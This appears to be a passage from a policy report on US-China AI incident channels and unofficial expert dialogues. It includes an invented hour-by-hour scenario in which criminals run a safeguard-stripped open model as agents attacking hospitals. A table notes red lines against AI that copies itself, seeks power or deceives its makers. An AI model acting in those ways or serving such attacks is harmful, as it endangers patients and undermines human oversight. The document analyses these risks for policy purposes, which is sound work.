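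Washington and Moscow test their hotline every hour. An AI channel could have an automatic test every day, an unannounced message for a human every week, and a joint exercise twice a year. Frequent tests catch expired keys and wrong numbers. They also make silence easier to interpret, because an officer who has answered every week for a year and fails to answer an emergency message has probably been ordered not to reply. Neither China nor the United States could then easily blame a missed call on the equipment, though both could still use silence as pressure. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise call for a "habit of talking" before the two governments need it.

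The two governments set up a similar channel under their 2015 cyber agreement, a hotline for cybercrime cases, and held a tabletop exercise in 2016. They folded the cybercrime talks into a broader dialogue in 2017, and that soon lapsed too. The hotline's main weakness was that it depended on a series of ministerial meetings. Tests of the AI channel should therefore continue even if nobody schedules another round of the AI dialogue.

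### An attack on hospitals, hour by hour

In this invented case, a criminal group in a third country uses AI agents to attack 31 hospitals in Ohio. The agents run on a Chinese open model whose safeguards the group has removed. The channel exists and follows the rules suggested above. It is a Tuesday in January, and Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Ohio.

**Hour 0 (14:00 in Ohio, 03:00 in Beijing).** Patient-record and laboratory systems stop working. Hospitals turn ambulances away and postpone operations. Staff think this is an ordinary ransomware attack, in which criminals lock computer systems and demand money, so nobody has a reason to contact China.

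**Hour 3.** CISA notices that the attackers change their methods within seconds at many hospitals at once, which suggests AI agents. Investigators find instructions to the agents on a hospital server and recognise the Chinese model. Some of the commands come from rented servers in Guangdong. The attack now meets the definition of an urgent incident, but US officials hesitate. One intelligence official worries that a warning will reveal how Americans traced the servers, and another suspects the Chinese government. These doubts, all on the American side, are the first thing that could stall the channel.

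**Hour 5 (19:00, 08:00).** The American desk sends the server addresses and file fingerprints. It asks China to cut off the servers and preserve their records, and says the United States has not decided who is responsible. The Chinese duty officer confirms within half an hour that she has read the message. The exchange is already useful, because American officials no longer have to wonder whether China is ignoring them, and Chinese hospitals can check for the same files.

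**Hour 8.** The cloud company in Guangdong wants a police order before it cuts off a customer. The model's developer can't switch anything off, because the criminals run their own copy. The developer could help identify the altered version and explain which safeguards the criminals removed, but its lawyers fear American sanctions and advise it to say nothing. An American senator says on television that China is attacking hospitals.

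**Hour 9 (23:00, 12:00).** Chinese leaders are deciding how to respond to the senator, and the Foreign Ministry tells the political desk to wait. On the old military lines, this would probably have ended the conversation. Here, the technical desk can still send its approved reply that the police have the server addresses and that the desk will write again at 16:00 Beijing time. If Xi's office orders both desks to stop, the channel fails, but the Americans at least know the silence is deliberate.

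**Hour 13 (03:00, 16:00).** The cloud company cuts off the servers. The agents lose contact with seven hospitals but move to servers in two other countries, which the channel does not cover. A hospital in Chongqing then finds the same malicious files on its network and removes them before the agents do any damage. The American warning has protected Chinese patients, which gives Beijing a much stronger reason to keep helping.

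**Hour 24 (14:00, 03:00).** Washington asks who rented the servers. Beijing replies that answering would require a formal request for legal assistance, which could take months. The channel was never meant to replace police cooperation, and pressing the question might delay other messages. Beijing also denies any part in the attack. American officials cannot verify the denial, but the decision to cut off the servers is some evidence for it.

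If the group instead attacked Chinese hospitals with a closed American model, the developer could suspend the group's accounts within minutes and would have records of the instructions given to the agents. The slowest step might be in China, where officials would have to admit that their hospitals had failed. American officials might resist handing over anything that revealed the model's abilities. In both cases the channel is more useful for protecting other systems than for identifying the culprit.

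### Signs of a channel that exists only on paper

Governments have good reason to keep the details of an emergency line secret, but outsiders can ask about many of these signs without learning anything sensitive:

- The governments have announced the channel several times but never say when they last tested it.
- Callers need an appointment, or have to explain their subject before anyone will put them through.
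- The desk has no night staff, although noon in Washington is midnight or later in Beijing.
- Duty officers can confirm receipt only after asking a minister.
- Each side has named an agency but not the people who answer, or the names are out of date.
- AI companies don't know whom in their own government to call.
- A cross-border accident becomes public, and the other government learns of it from the news.
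- Messages stop whenever the presidents quarrel and resume just before they meet.
- Both governments use the channel to complain about the other's models and never to report a problem with their own.

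## Keeping contact when governments stop talking

Private experts from the two countries can keep talking when the incident channel goes silent or official talks are not scheduled, as they did during the 28 months between the Geneva meeting and the New York session. They cannot replace the incident channel, because nobody outside government can say whether a government ordered an attack.

### What private experts can do that officials cannot

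When an official suggests an idea, the other side may take it as an offer. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, told Brookings that unofficial talks give governments "total deniability". Governments can adopt some of what the experts propose and ignore the rest. He also said that officials seldom have time for "100-hour dialogues" or "50-page studies".

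Agreeing on definitions can take years. The five recognised nuclear powers needed about ten to produce the joint glossary of nuclear terms they published in 2022. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams used it as a model for their glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (Brookings, 2025) includes speakers' accounts of this work. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that besides defining phrases such as "meaningful human control", the group wanted to find out why the two sides understood them differently. Officials will need to understand those differences if they try to turn general promises about human control into rules for military AI.

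The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, wrote scenarios about accidents in which players could not tell which country was at fault. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. Each delegation sometimes chose the scenario, and the other learned from this what its counterparts feared most.

Before the early rounds, each side also wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, said these memos weakened an argument for cutting corners on safety. If Americans believe that Chinese developers don't understand the dangers and will rush ahead, they may see little point in being careful themselves, and the Chinese may reason the same way about Americans.

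Unofficial talks have also proved durable. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue held 11 rounds between October 2019 and January 2025, and Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 by June 2026. The dialogue met about every six months both before and after January 2025, although no official AI talks took place in the later period. China halted official arms control talks in July 2024, but nuclear experts held the second meeting of a US-China dialogue on preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear use in 2025, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit. The organisers planned a third meeting in Beijing for around October 2026.

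### Two dialogues and what they have produced

Brookings proposed its dialogue to Tsinghua in July 2019, when few diplomats were interested in AI. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, now leads the American team. In 2026 members of both teams published essays on misuse by non-state actors. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes common safety guidelines so that criminals cannot switch to the country whose models have the weakest safeguards. He also wants the governments to exchange information about people who try to misuse models, including examples of their prompts, and to set up emergency lines.

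The three replies are more cautious. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings points out that computers and biological laboratories are harder to monitor than missile sites. Of the two Chinese authors, Qi Haotian wants small steps that do not hold back countries still developing their AI industries. Zheng Lefeng doubts that two countries can contain a technology that spreads so easily, and would take any agreement to the United Nations. The essays appeared before the May summit, and the presidents agreed on an incident channel in September. Several other people had also proposed one, so the timing is weak evidence that the essays influenced anyone.

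Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from several countries. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five IDAIS meetings.

| Meeting | Date | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
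| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | 18–20 October 2023 | Coordinated safety research and governance |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines, including no AI that copies itself, seeks power or deceives its makers |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Emergency plans, and proof from developers that they will not cross the red lines |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend |
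| London | 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The London statement predicted that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. By then both dialogues had turned to discussing misuse, which Bessent also chose as a subject for the official talks. The experts may have influenced the governments, or both may have been reacting to the same models.

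### Did this work lead to Geneva and Lima?

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue "helped lay the groundwork" for the Geneva talks, but they give no evidence. A China-US Focus article makes a similar claim about unofficial talks in general.

The dates don't support the claim. Biden and Xi had already agreed, in November 2023, to hold the Geneva talks when Brookings published *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* in April 2024, with advice to the governments from Kahl and Ryan Hass, who directs its China centre. The glossary came out three months after Geneva. The dialogue may have helped earlier by making official AI talks seem normal, but the Bletchley summit and the rapid spread of chatbots were doing that too.

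Hass's own account is the strongest evidence against the claim that the unofficial dialogue laid the groundwork for the Geneva meeting. In July 2026 he called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. He has taken part in the dialogue for seven years and has every reason to give it credit. If the dialogue did lay the groundwork, the officials in Geneva made little use of it.

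The case that the dialogue influenced the Lima statement is stronger. Kahl said in January 2025 that the experts had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches, and that his team was proud to see the presidents endorse the principle. He did not say that the negotiators had used the experts' work. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps to fund the dialogue, went further and credited the glossary. The order of events is consistent with such influence, since the experts agreed first and the glossary came out three months before the statement.

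But the idea was already common. GCSP's *P5 Experts Roundtable*, published by a security policy centre in Geneva, summarises a June 2024 meeting of experts from the five nuclear powers. According to the summary, a joint declaration on human responsibility for nuclear decisions should be achievable because all five countries had already made such statements. The roundtable belonged to a separate unofficial process, whose organisers had also consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors, according to Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface*. There is as much reason to credit the roundtable for Lima as there is to credit the Brookings dialogue. The presidents may also have needed no help from experts, because the promise required little of them.

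Unofficial talks that fail get less publicity than those that succeed. Jiang (2026) describes a US-China dialogue that warned about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. It had no visible effect on either government's policy, even though its subject is closely related to the presidents' Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. The most likely contribution of unofficial talks to that statement was to show American officials that Chinese experts would accept the wording. Proving a larger role would require a draft that passed from the experts to the negotiators, or an account from someone who negotiated the text.

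### Advice for organisers

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the most detailed advice on running such meetings. The advice is meant for meetings where private, mostly technical participants discuss catastrophic accidents.

**Participants.** Organisers should choose people who will look beyond official positions and who know the people they hope to influence. Participants should understand that the others may have little power. Otherwise, a scientist who argues for caution may lose the group's trust when her company does the opposite. Guests from other countries can make a meeting feel less like a contest, but most countries with leading AI experts are American allies, so guests from those countries may make the meeting feel skewed against China.

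Funders of these dialogues should have no strong political associations. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons, lost credibility in the United States because they took money from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom many Americans considered too friendly to communism. Forrest's company sells most of its iron ore to China. There is no sign that this has influenced the Brookings dialogue, but a critic in Washington could use it to discredit the dialogue.

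Participants should be free to use what they hear, as long as they don't reveal who said it. Organisers might also withhold some names, then publish a summary so that others know experts in both countries are worried. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing for the first few years, which Meserole said helped to build trust.

**Continuity.** Participants who return each time build stronger relationships and know the rules, while newcomers widen the network. The study recommends a balance but gives no ratio. Meserole's experience favours keeping a core group, because the teams had already met in person when the pandemic forced them online.

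Unofficial talks could spread dangerous knowledge, so organisers should forbid participants from sharing technical details that would help someone build a more capable model. They could also leave out researchers who work on the most advanced models. However, Guest and colleagues think the added risk is small, because researchers who want to share such insights can already publish them. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) add that a participant can reveal how advanced a country's AI is just by describing where its companies are investing. They suggest safer subjects, such as lessons from regulation and methods for noticing when a model behaves abnormally.

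This advice rests on thin evidence. Guest and colleagues drew on three earlier series or events, two handbooks by experienced organisers, and their own judgement. The handbooks deal mainly with violent conflicts. Chinese scientists played little part in Pugwash. The Asilomar conference of 1975, which produced safety guidelines for genetic engineering, had 139 participants, only 12 of them from countries that were not American allies. The researchers acknowledge most of these limits, but they did not measure whether dialogues that follow the advice achieve more. Fynn Heide, a co-author, now runs the organisation behind IDAIS, which has let him try out the advice but also gives him a stake in it.

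At least one of the study's recommendations looks doubtful. The study suggests spending little time on military uses of AI, because discussing them encourages people to think about winning. But the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has discussed military AI from the start, and its strongest claim to influence concerns nuclear weapons.

### Who can speak freely, who is listening, and who can travel

Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than Americans do, which may limit what they can say. In the 2026 essays, for example, Zheng attributes the failure of the Geneva talks partly to the American change of government but mentions no specific Chinese failing. When a Chinese scholar agrees to something, an American cannot easily tell whether it is a personal view or an approved position. Those ties can also be useful, because what the scholar reports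 back is more likely to reach someone in power.

The Americans have the opposite problem. They can criticise Washington freely, but officials may not be listening. Kahl served under Biden, which probably makes Trump's staff less likely to listen to him. In the 1960s President Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash because it feared being attacked for dealing with communist sympathisers.

Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to talk directly, and that some worry about future travel or consequences for their employers. In 2020 Trump barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military research, and Biden kept the order. In 2023 China broadened its counter-espionage law to cover more kinds of documents and data, which makes technical conversations there riskier for foreigners. Xiao recommends meeting online or in other countries. She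 had said in 2025 that each new round of sanctions made the unofficial dialogue more difficult, so other disputes still affect it.

### Multilateral meetings as a fallback

If bilateral talks stop, American and Chinese officials can still meet in larger groups. China attended the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and signed its declaration alongside the United States. The scientific report that the summit commissioned has continued, and 29 countries nominated advisers for the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Xiao uses the report's risk categories in her proposed agenda, so experts in both countries have some common vocabulary.

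China has been absent from the network of government AI safety institutes since the United States and nine other members launched it in November 2024. A few months later, Chinese institutions presented a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Researchers from the two sides can still work together through Singapore, which belongs to the network. Researchers from Huawei and Fudan University contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) alongside Japan's safety institute.

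China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. Chinese officials present the organization mainly as a way to cooperate on innovation. Some Americans see it as a rival to Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains.

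| Forum | China | United States | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institutes' network | Outside | Founding member | No sign that China has joined |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founder | Outside | Founding agreement signed in July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Member | Member | First session in July 2026; second due in May 2027 |

Only the UN dialogue includes both countries. All 193 UN members could take part in its first session, in Geneva, but the United States sent a White House adviser rather than a senior official. In the consultations beforehand, governments' top priority was helping countries with less AI capacity, while most other groups ranked safety first. The UN has authorised only one more session. A forum this large and infrequent will not produce test methods or emergency procedures for the United States and China.

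International conferences give experts a reason to be in the same city. Edelman and Xiao appeared on stage together at a UN conference in Geneva in summer 2026, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams planned a round of talks alongside the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Such events let experts meet without asking either government to host them. The next UN session will be less convenient because it is in New York, and Chinese experts will need American visas.
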